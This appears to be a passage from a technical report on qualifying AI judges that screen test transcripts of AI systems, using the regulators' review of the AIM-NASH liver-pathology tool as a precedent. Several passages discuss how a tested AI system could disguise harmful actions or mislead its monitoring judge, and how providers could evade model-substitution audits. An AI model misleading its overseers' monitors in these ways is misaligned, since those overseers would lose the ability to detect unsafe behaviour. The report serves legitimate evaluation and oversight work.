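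The team used a less formal version of the test to monitor 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. The team found 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, and none affected OpenAI's 19 services. Nobody confirmed the changes. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details, and one of them, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly.

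Only 23 per cent of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach return log probabilities, so in 2026 they published B3IT, a method that needs only the text of the reply. It looks for prompts for which two first tokens have almost exactly the same probability. With the randomness setting at its minimum, the model sometimes answers with one and sometimes with the other, but after a slight change in the model it always answers with the same one. The team checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. According to a public changelog, one of these occurred because the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters. A triage tool that still requested the old model by name would have received verdicts from the new one.

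*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the harder case in which a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Its method scores how unlikely the advertised model would be to write each reply, adjusts for legitimate differences in settings, and counts the replies that remain very unlikely. The method requires a copy of the advertised model's weights.

| Method | What the user needs | Detection | Cost |
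|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | A service that returns log probabilities | AUC of 0.915 on small deliberate changes | $0.14 a year, checking hourly |
| B3IT | Near-tied prompts, found for 78 per cent of 131 services | AUC of 0.90 on small deliberate changes | $2.20 a year, checking hourly |
| *API-TAIL* | The advertised model's weights | At least 69 per cent of audits in 13 of 16 settings, when 10 per cent of replies came from a substitute | Under $0.16 in fees per audit of 200 requests, plus a few minutes of computing |

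The AUC is the probability that the test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first two figures come from different sets of models and are only roughly comparable.

*API-TAIL* raised false alarms in at most 6.9 per cent of audits on any of 26 ordinary services with honest providers. It also flagged a service that adds its own system prompt in 79 to 99 per cent of audits, which is useful because such a prompt could alter a triage tool's verdicts. However, it rarely detected the substitution of the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. Even when a quarter of the replies came from that release, *API-TAIL* detected it in at most 7 per cent of audits of long replies.

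A dishonest provider could also defeat a test by recognising it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that the provider could send unusual queries to the genuine model and everything else to a substitute. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that randomly mixing replies from the two models makes the substitution harder to detect. An honest provider that updates its servers has no reason to do either, so the tests detect silent updates more reliably than fraud.

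None of these tests measures the miss rate. An alarm means that something changed, though the change may be harmless, and the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that every verdict is the same. The tests are still worth running because they cost so little. The developer of the triage tool could run one before and after each set of 20,000 transcripts. If the two results differ, the developer withdraws credit for all 19,500 closed transcripts until it has retested the tool, since it can't tell which of them the changed model read.

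### Keeping a test set for requalification

A developer can save time at the next update by keeping a set of labelled transcripts that it never uses for development, though the set loses value with use. One risk is that the supplier of a hosted model might train on the transcripts sent to it, unless the contract forbids this.

Repeated attempts on the same test set also make a pass weaker evidence, even if nobody reads the transcripts or adjusts the prompt to fit them. A version whose true miss rate is exactly 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing the 299-case test by luck. If the developer tries ten such versions and keeps the first that passes, the chance of accepting one rises to about 40 per cent, assuming their errors are independent.

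The developer can collect 299 fresh cases for every test or reuse one larger set. Fresh cases for all five Opus releases in 2026 would have come to 1,495. To reuse a set for up to ten attempts, the developer needs 528 cases with no misses, the same number as when choosing among ten cut-offs. Reuse works only if the people who choose the next version learn only whether each version passed or failed, so someone else should hold the set and run the test. Even then, the developer has to add cases when new kinds of attack appear.

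### Running both versions side by side

A test set contains only cases that someone thought to include, so running both versions on the same live transcripts reveals differences that the test set may miss. In the running example, the old version flags 500 transcripts, the new version flags 520, and 380 are on both lists. Reviewers who read every transcript flagged by either version read 640 instead of 500, which takes about 12 extra hours at five minutes per transcript. Running the second version also adds about $4,600 if it costs as much to run as ScopeBench's judge.

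The reviewers might find 10 unsafe transcripts among the 120 that only the old version flagged, and 15 among the 140 that only the new version flagged. The developer can then look for what the first 10 have in common, since the new version would have closed them. The comparison doesn't reveal unsafe transcripts that both versions closed, so it can only supplement the test on known-unsafe cases. The developer can run it only while the supplier still offers the old version.

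For judges that give a numerical score, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing the new judge on a frozen set of cases from the same field before it scores anything that matters. The right response depends on what has changed:

- If the whole scale has moved but the order of the cases is the same, the developer can calibrate the scores, for instance by lowering the cut-off from 30 to 20.
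- If cases have changed places, the developer has to score them all again with the new judge, because no adjustment of the scale can restore the old order.
- If the new judge can no longer tell the cases apart, the developer should not use it.

The two versions each missed 100 transcripts but had only 40 of those misses in common, so they must differ by more than a shift in scale. If scale were the only difference, the more lenient version would have missed every transcript the stricter one missed, and since the totals are equal, both would have missed the same 100.

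### Change plans agreed in advance

Requalifying from scratch after every update could discourage a developer from adopting a better model. The FDA's predetermined change control plan partly solves this problem for medical devices that contain AI. As Zietsman summarises it, the manufacturer defines in advance which kinds of change to the model are allowed and what performance would trigger a new submission. Zietsman considers the plan the closest thing in any regulated sector to an explicit limit on how long an approval stays valid. Regulators also set terms for later changes when they qualified an AI-based pathology tool.

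A similar plan for the triage tool could look like this:

| Change | What the developer does before the tool may close transcripts again |
|---|---|
| New serving software or hardware, same weights | Reruns a fixed set of transcripts, and does the full test if more labels change than between two runs of the old set-up |
| New prompt, settings or reference material | Tests the tool on 299 unseen unsafe attack transcripts and 29 unseen unsafe flattery transcripts, with no misses allowed |
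| New version of the same model | Does the same test, then runs both versions side by side on one project |
| Model from a different supplier, or a new kind of transcript | Starts a new qualification, because the plan doesn't cover it |

Each full test would also include safe transcripts, to check the false alarm rate. The plan's main benefit is that the developer commits to the pass mark before knowing how the new version performs. Once a supplier has announced a withdrawal date and a project is waiting, a miss or two can start to look acceptable. The plan takes effort to write and can't anticipate every change. Someone outside the project also needs to approve it, and a developer of general-purpose AI usually has no certification authority to ask.

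### Europe's draft rule for static models

European drug regulators have proposed limiting which AI models may be used in making medicines. The limits are in Annex 22, a planned addition to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice. The draft published by the inspection body PIC/S covers AI models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It applies to static models, whose parameters do not change during use. European Pharmaceutical Review reports that the draft excludes models that keep learning in operation but leaves room for LLMs in non-critical work.

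A pinned LLM has fixed parameters, but GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the draft also bars probabilistic models such as LLMs from critical uses. Under such a rule, the developer of the triage tool could use a small classifier with frozen weights but not a pinned LLM, even if the LLM had the lower miss rate. That seems too strict for a tool whose miss rate the developer can measure. Supporters of the rule can reply that an LLM's answers may vary between runs, so one good result is weaker evidence that the next will be good.

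The text may still change. During the 2025 consultation, respondents supported allowing generative AI. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) began to reassess the exclusion and scheduled a workshop on it for 30 June and 1 July 2026. In November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described the annex as a draft. Scilife, a software company, reports that EMA's inspectors aim to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026 and that no adoption date has been set.

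### When the tool stays the same and the tested system changes

Pinning protects a tool's qualification only while its inputs stay the same. The draft requirements for the triage tool allow it to read transcripts from one named AI system. A new version of that system may write longer answers, use new software or disguise a harmful action in a way that is new to the tool. Using the pinned tool on the new version does not count as unchanged reuse under DO-330, because the tool's operational requirements have to change.

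This is normal, since developers test an AI system mainly because it is new. They will therefore often use a pinned tool to evaluate systems that didn't exist when the tool was qualified.

The loss of accuracy can be large and hard to notice. Suppose the tool misses 0.5 per cent of familiar attack transcripts but half of those in a new style, and 30 per cent of the new system's unsafe transcripts are in that style. Its miss rate rises from 0.5 to about 15 per cent. Repeating the original test would give the same good result, because neither the tool nor the test transcripts have changed.

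A small test on new material is much more informative. If the developer collects 29 unsafe transcripts that fairly represent the new system, the tool has a 99 per cent chance of missing at least one. If its miss rate were still 0.5 per cent, the chance would be about 14 per cent. As with the original test, people have to find these transcripts without relying on the tool.

Replacing the old judge with a newer one may help, but if the judge and the tested system change together, the developer can't tell which one changed the results. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies this problem and simulates a change of judge by switching to a smaller model and by giving the same model a stricter scoring prompt. A developer can separate the two effects by having the old and new judges each read transcripts from both the old and new systems. The table gives invented figures for the share of transcripts flagged.

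| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| New judge | 3.5% | 2.8% |

If a developer replaced the system and the judge at the same time, the share of transcripts flagged would rise from 2.5 to 2.8 per cent, entirely because the new judge is stricter. The developer might conclude that the new system behaves worse, although each judge flags a fifth fewer transcripts from the new system than from the old one. These lower rates could still be misleading if the new system misbehaves in ways that neither judge recognises, which people would discover only by reading the transcripts that the judges did not flag.

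## Which AI-based tools have been formally accepted, and on what terms?

AIM-NASH, an AI tool that grades liver biopsies in drug trials, is a close precedent for qualifying an AI judge. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted its opinion on the tool on 27 February 2025 and described it as the agency's first opinion on an AI-based method. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced its qualification of AIM-NASH on 8 December 2025 and called it the first AI drug development tool the agency had qualified (FDA, 2025). Both agencies keep a pathologist responsible for every biopsy, but they appear to differ on whether the tool may replace other pathologists.

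Neither decision gives AIM-NASH a TQL or a TCL, because those scales are for aviation and cars. The agencies still had to settle the same question of credit: which human checks a trial may drop when it uses the tool.

### What AIM-NASH grades

MASH, formerly called NASH, is a severe form of fatty liver disease that can lead to cirrhosis. Drug trials use biopsies to decide who may enter and whether the treatment worked. A pathologist grades four features: fat in the liver (steatosis) from 0 to 3, inflammation from 0 to 3, swollen liver cells (ballooning) from 0 to 2, and scarring (fibrosis) from 0 to 4.

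Experts often disagree about these grades. In one of the validation studies, pairs of pathologists gave the same inflammation grade only 45 per cent of the time and the same steatosis grade 70 per cent of the time. Trials therefore commonly use two central readers, with a third to settle disagreements.

PathAI, a company in Boston, built AIM-NASH to grade digital scans of the biopsy slides. One group of models marks the fat, inflammation, ballooning and scarring in each image. PathAI trained these models on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists. A second group, trained on the scores of ten pathologists, turns the marked image into grades. During training, these models also estimated how far each pathologist tended to grade too high or too low, so that the tool could leave those biases out of its own grades.

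### The stated use

EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) defines a "context of use", which serves much the same purpose as tool operational requirements. A single central pathologist may use the tool to help grade biopsies in phase 2 and phase 3 MASH trials, for enrolment and for measuring results. The slides must be scanned with an Aperio AT2. The pathologist must confirm that the sample is good enough to grade, look for any other disease, and accept or reject each of the four grades.

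PathAI's original proposal omitted the number of pathologists involved, which determines the credit the tool receives. EMA expects the tool and one pathologist to replace a panel of three.

The pathologist can reject the tool's grade only if it differs from their own by two points or more. If the grades are within one point of each other, the pathologist records agreement and the tool's grade stands. Otherwise, the slide goes to a second pathologist. If the two pathologists still disagree, the first one's grade is final.

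Ballooning has only three grades, so under this rule a pathologist can never reject the tool's middle grade as wrong, because no other grade is two points away. The middle grade is common, and expert consensus gave it to 49 per cent of the samples in one study. The pathologist can still reject the slide for poor quality or signs of another disease.

### How PathAI validated it

PathAI kept the biopsies for its main validation studies separate from those it used for training. Two experts set the reference grade for each biopsy. If they disagreed, a third decided without knowing what they had disagreed about. At least three other pathologists then graded each biopsy by hand. PathAI compared the tool's grades and each pathologist's grades with the reference grades.

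The measure was a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On a scale from 0 to 3, a one-point difference costs a third as much as a three-point difference. The test asked whether the tool was non-inferior, meaning not worse than individual pathologists by more than a fixed margin:

difference = kappa of tool with reference − kappa of individual pathologists with reference

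The tool passed if the lower end of the 95 per cent interval for this difference was above −0.1. PathAI justified this margin partly by citing how much agreement varied between pairs of its own experts.

The first main study tested the tool without a pathologist on 607 samples. The tool passed on all four features, but only narrowly on steatosis, where the interval ran from −0.095 to 0.006. The second study enrolled 1,501 cases and tested the full workflow, with six pathologists reviewing the tool's grades. It also reported how the tool would have performed without their review.

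| Feature | Individual pathologists | Pathologist with tool | Tool alone | Difference with tool (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) |

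The tool helped most with the two features that people find hardest to grade, but it made almost no difference to accuracy for steatosis and fibrosis.

EMA pointed out that individual pathologists were not the most relevant comparison, because the tool would replace a panel. PathAI therefore also compared the assisted pathologists' grades with the combined grades of several unassisted pathologists. The tool scored slightly lower than the panel but stayed within the margin. This analysis was exploratory, so the evidence for replacing a panel is weaker than the evidence for matching one pathologist.

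Some slides had no grade because they were blurred or otherwise unusable. Leaving such cases out can make a tool look better than it is, so EMA asked about them. PathAI repeated the calculation with the missing grades filled in as unfavourably as possible for the tool and as favourably as possible for the manual readers. In the larger study, the tool still passed on every feature. Developers of AI judges could use the same check for transcripts that the judge refuses or fails to process.

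### Where the evidence fell short

EMA asked PathAI for figures showing which way its tool errs, which a kappa does not show. Many trials recruit patients with stage 2 or 3 fibrosis. Assisted readers recognised 9.3 percentage points more of the patients with those stages than individual pathologists did, but correctly excluded 8.6 points fewer of the patients without them. The kappa for fibrosis barely changed despite both shifts.

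Few samples showed mild disease. In the larger study, only 0.8 per cent had no inflammation and 0.9 per cent had no fibrosis, about a dozen cases each. Even a perfect result on 12 cases is consistent with an error rate of up to 22 per cent. PathAI replied that trials mostly enrol people with more advanced disease. EMA accepted this for biopsies taken after treatment but noted that it was less true of screening, where the tool also has to recognise people who should not enter. When the tool had to separate fibrosis stages 0 and 1 from the rest, the interval reached −0.129, outside the margin.

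The tool also missed one of its targets for consistency. PathAI had different operators scan the same slides at three sites and aimed to show more than 85 per cent agreement between the resulting grades. Average agreement was 85 to 91 per cent, but only the figure for ballooning was high enough to rule out true agreement below the target. Pathologists agree with one another far less often, and EMA accepted the result.

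Another study tested the coloured overlays that show a pathologist where the tool found each feature. The overlays for ballooning marked enough of the affected cells 87 per cent of the time, but the lower end of the confidence interval was 83 per cent, below the required 85. EMA stated that the study had formally failed, but expected little effect on the tool's validity because a pathologist also examines the slide.

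EMA's acceptance of a missed target is defensible when the reasons are public and the shortfall is small. It also means that EMA based qualification on its judgement of the whole body of evidence, using discretion that a developer approving its own judge should not give itself.

### How much the pathologist adds

EMA repeatedly relied on the pathologist as a safeguard, but the pathologist's review hardly changed the measured accuracy. Kappa rose most for fibrosis, from 0.636 for the tool alone to 0.653 with the pathologist's review. For the other three features, the gain was 0.003 or less.

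The one-point rule helps explain this. Pathologists differed from the tool by one point in 15 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the feature, but by two points in fewer than 2 per cent. Most of their disagreements therefore did not affect the final grade.

A one-point difference can matter a great deal in these trials because a common measure of success is an improvement of at least one fibrosis stage. Suppose a patient has stage 3 fibrosis before and after treatment, but the tool grades the second biopsy as stage 2. A pathologist who sees stage 3 would still accept the tool's grade, and the trial could count the patient as improved.

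The rule is still defensible because pathologists often differ from one another by a point, and letting each of them adjust the tool's grade would bring back the inconsistency the tool was meant to reduce. The pathologist also checks for problems the tool does not grade, such as another liver disease or a damaged sample, and kappa does not measure the benefit of those checks. But the rule makes the tool the main source of the grade. EMA recognised this and advised drug companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect differs between slides graded mainly by the tool and rejected slides graded by people.

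The choice of grader can change a trial's outcome. In an earlier trial of the drug pegbelfermin, the difference between drug and placebo was not statistically significant with manual grading, but it was when PathAI applied the tool alone. PathAI's *A New Path Forward* reports a similar reversal in WAYFIND, a trial in patients with cirrhosis, where the combination treatment missed its main target with manual grades but met it with the tool's.

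These reversals do not show that the tool's grades were right, since a biased grader could also produce a significant result. EMA was reassured because the tool increased the apparent drug effect in some trials and reduced it in others. In a semaglutide trial, for example, it reduced the apparent effect of the lower doses.

### One tool, two sets of terms

According to the FDA's announcement, pathologists are fully responsible for the final interpretation. They review the whole slide image and the tool's output before accepting or rejecting its grades. The FDA reports that, in validation, readers using the tool agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did.

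*FDA Qualifies First AI Drug Development Tool*, a trade news report, adds that the tool must fit into the usual process of two readers and a tiebreaker without replacing any of them, and that drug companies should submit a plan for its use as early as possible. EMA's terms, by contrast, allow a trial to remove a reader.

PathAI (2025) announced the FDA's decision by saying that the tool "allows a single pathologist to provide" assessments at scale. This wording is closer to EMA's terms than to the FDA's reported terms. A user who read only the vendor's statement could easily claim more credit than the FDA gave, so a certificate's exact terms matter more than its existence.

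Three readers may not give three independent opinions if they all see the tool's grade. In the larger validation study, several pathologists used the tool to read the same small group of slides. Their pairwise kappas ranged from 0.91 to 1, while those for manual reading of the shared slides ranged from −0.05 to 0.74. Some of that improvement may be genuine, but people who start from the same grade will tend to agree even when it is wrong. If both readers on a panel see the tool's grade first, they will rarely need the tiebreaker.

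### The locked model and later changes

PathAI locked the model after it passed a test on biopsies not used in training. The company stored the model's structure and weights under unique identifiers and froze the versions of the software used in development, so it could recreate the environment later. EMA's opinion applies only to this locked version of the tool.

The lock rules out further training, but it did not stop every change. PathAI moved the tool from version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0 during validation, and the version history also lists 1.2.1, 1.3.1 and 1.4. The company classified all of these changes as low-risk, in some cases after retesting a limited number of slides. EMA agreed with the classifications, but the company still decides first whether its own change is important.

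| Change | Consequence under EMA's opinion |
|---|---|
| Minor change | PathAI documents it, and every drug company that used the tool reports it when applying to market the drug |
| Major change, such as a relevant amount of new training data or a new context of use | PathAI validates the tool again, and EMA may require requalification |
| Many small changes, or several major ones | PathAI should discuss requalification with EMA |
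| Different scanner | The existing context of use does not cover it, so the new scanner needs its own validation |

Each drug application must report any changes to the tool since the version EMA assessed, because EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification. EMA acknowledged that this reporting could become impractical.

EMA also warned that a tool can lose accuracy even if the model stays the same, for instance when the patients or laboratory procedures change. PathAI plans to compare the tool's grades with expert consensus during real trials and to track how often pathologists disagree with it by one or two points. EMA supported the plan but thought the company's change procedure might not fully cover this gradual loss of accuracy. According to the opinion, nobody has yet found a satisfactory quantitative method for managing it.

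PathAI's claim that the tool is "100% repeatable" should also be read with care. The grades agreed perfectly when PathAI ran the tool five times in a further test, but agreement was 93 to 96 per cent when PathAI scanned the same slides on three different days.

### Testing the platform and testing the grades

AIM-NASH runs inside conventional software that stores slides and displays them to pathologists. PathAI validated this software separately by having three pathologists examine 159 cases both on screen and through a microscope. Their agreement with the reference diagnosis was 0.743 on screen and 0.745 through the microscope, a difference well within the permitted margin of 0.05. The result shows that pathologists can work from the screen, but it is not evidence that the AI's grades are correct.

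Another test checked whether the AI gave the same results on the platform as it had in development. It showed that the software had processed one sample twice and displayed duplicate results. PathAI fixed the fault and repeated the test.

Anyone relying on a certificate for an AI-based tool should check whether it covers the platform, the model or both. A certificate for a program that stores transcripts, sends them to an LLM and records the replies might be sound even though the LLM's miss rate is unknown.

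### What carries over to judges of AI systems

Much of the method would work for an AI judge. The triage tool's draft requirements already state a narrow use and record the exact configuration, but they include no comparison with the people the tool would replace.

Such a comparison is particularly useful for behaviours that experts find hard to define, such as flattery, where disagreement over the labels limits any judge's score. Suppose the triage tool and a single human reader each miss 5 per cent of unsafe transcripts, including 1 per cent that both miss. To show that the tool's miss rate is no more than 2 percentage points higher than the reader's, the developer would need about 770 unsafe transcripts if both missed the same number in the test.

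But a tool can match people and still perform poorly. AIM-NASH was clearly better than individual pathologists at grading inflammation, but its kappa was only 0.419, compared with 0.297 for the pathologists. A triage tool that misses 5 per cent of attack transcripts would fail the draft limit of 1 per cent, however many human readers miss. For serious harms, the developer needs an absolute limit as well as a comparison with human performance.

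| | AIM-NASH | Triage tool for the 20,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Stated use | Grades four features in biopsies from phase 2 and 3 MASH trials, using one scanner model | Flags or closes English transcripts from text-based tests of one AI system |
| Miss rate | No fixed limit; agreement with experts had to be close to that of individual pathologists | Below 1 per cent in attack tests and 10 per cent in flattery tests |
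| Human role | A pathologist reviews every biopsy; the FDA reportedly keeps the full panel | People read the 500 flagged transcripts and none of the 19,500 closed ones |
| Version control | PathAI controls and locks the model | The developer pins a version, but the supplier of a hosted model can withdraw it |
| Independent review | EMA and the FDA | None, unless the developer arranges it |

The human role is the most important difference. AIM-NASH is a precedent for a judge whose every verdict a person reviews, so it does not directly support closing transcripts unread. EMA did not conclude that human review is unnecessary, though a developer might argue this on the grounds that the pathologists added so little accuracy. That argument is weaker for AI systems, where a person reading the transcripts may notice a kind of misbehaviour that the judge's instructions do not cover.

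An AI system can also mislead its judge, which liver tissue cannot do. Only 100 of the 20,000 transcripts are unsafe, whereas moderate grades of liver disease are common enough to fill a test set. The evidence on mild liver disease is thin, which suggests how little even a large study can establish about rare cases.

Review time is another obstacle. PathAI sought EMA's advice in 2021, applied in June 2023 and received the final opinion 20 months later, after two rounds of written questions and a public consultation. A supplier could withdraw a hosted model during a review that long, so a faster scheme would have to approve the test set and pass marks first, then let the developer test each new version against them.

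Outside review was worth some delay in this case. PathAI ran the studies and recruited the pathologists, including those who set the reference grades. In response to EMA's questions, the company reported the direction of the tool's errors, accounted for missing grades and compared the tool with a panel. A developer without a regulator could give an outside evaluator the same power to demand further analysis before an AI judge's verdicts count.
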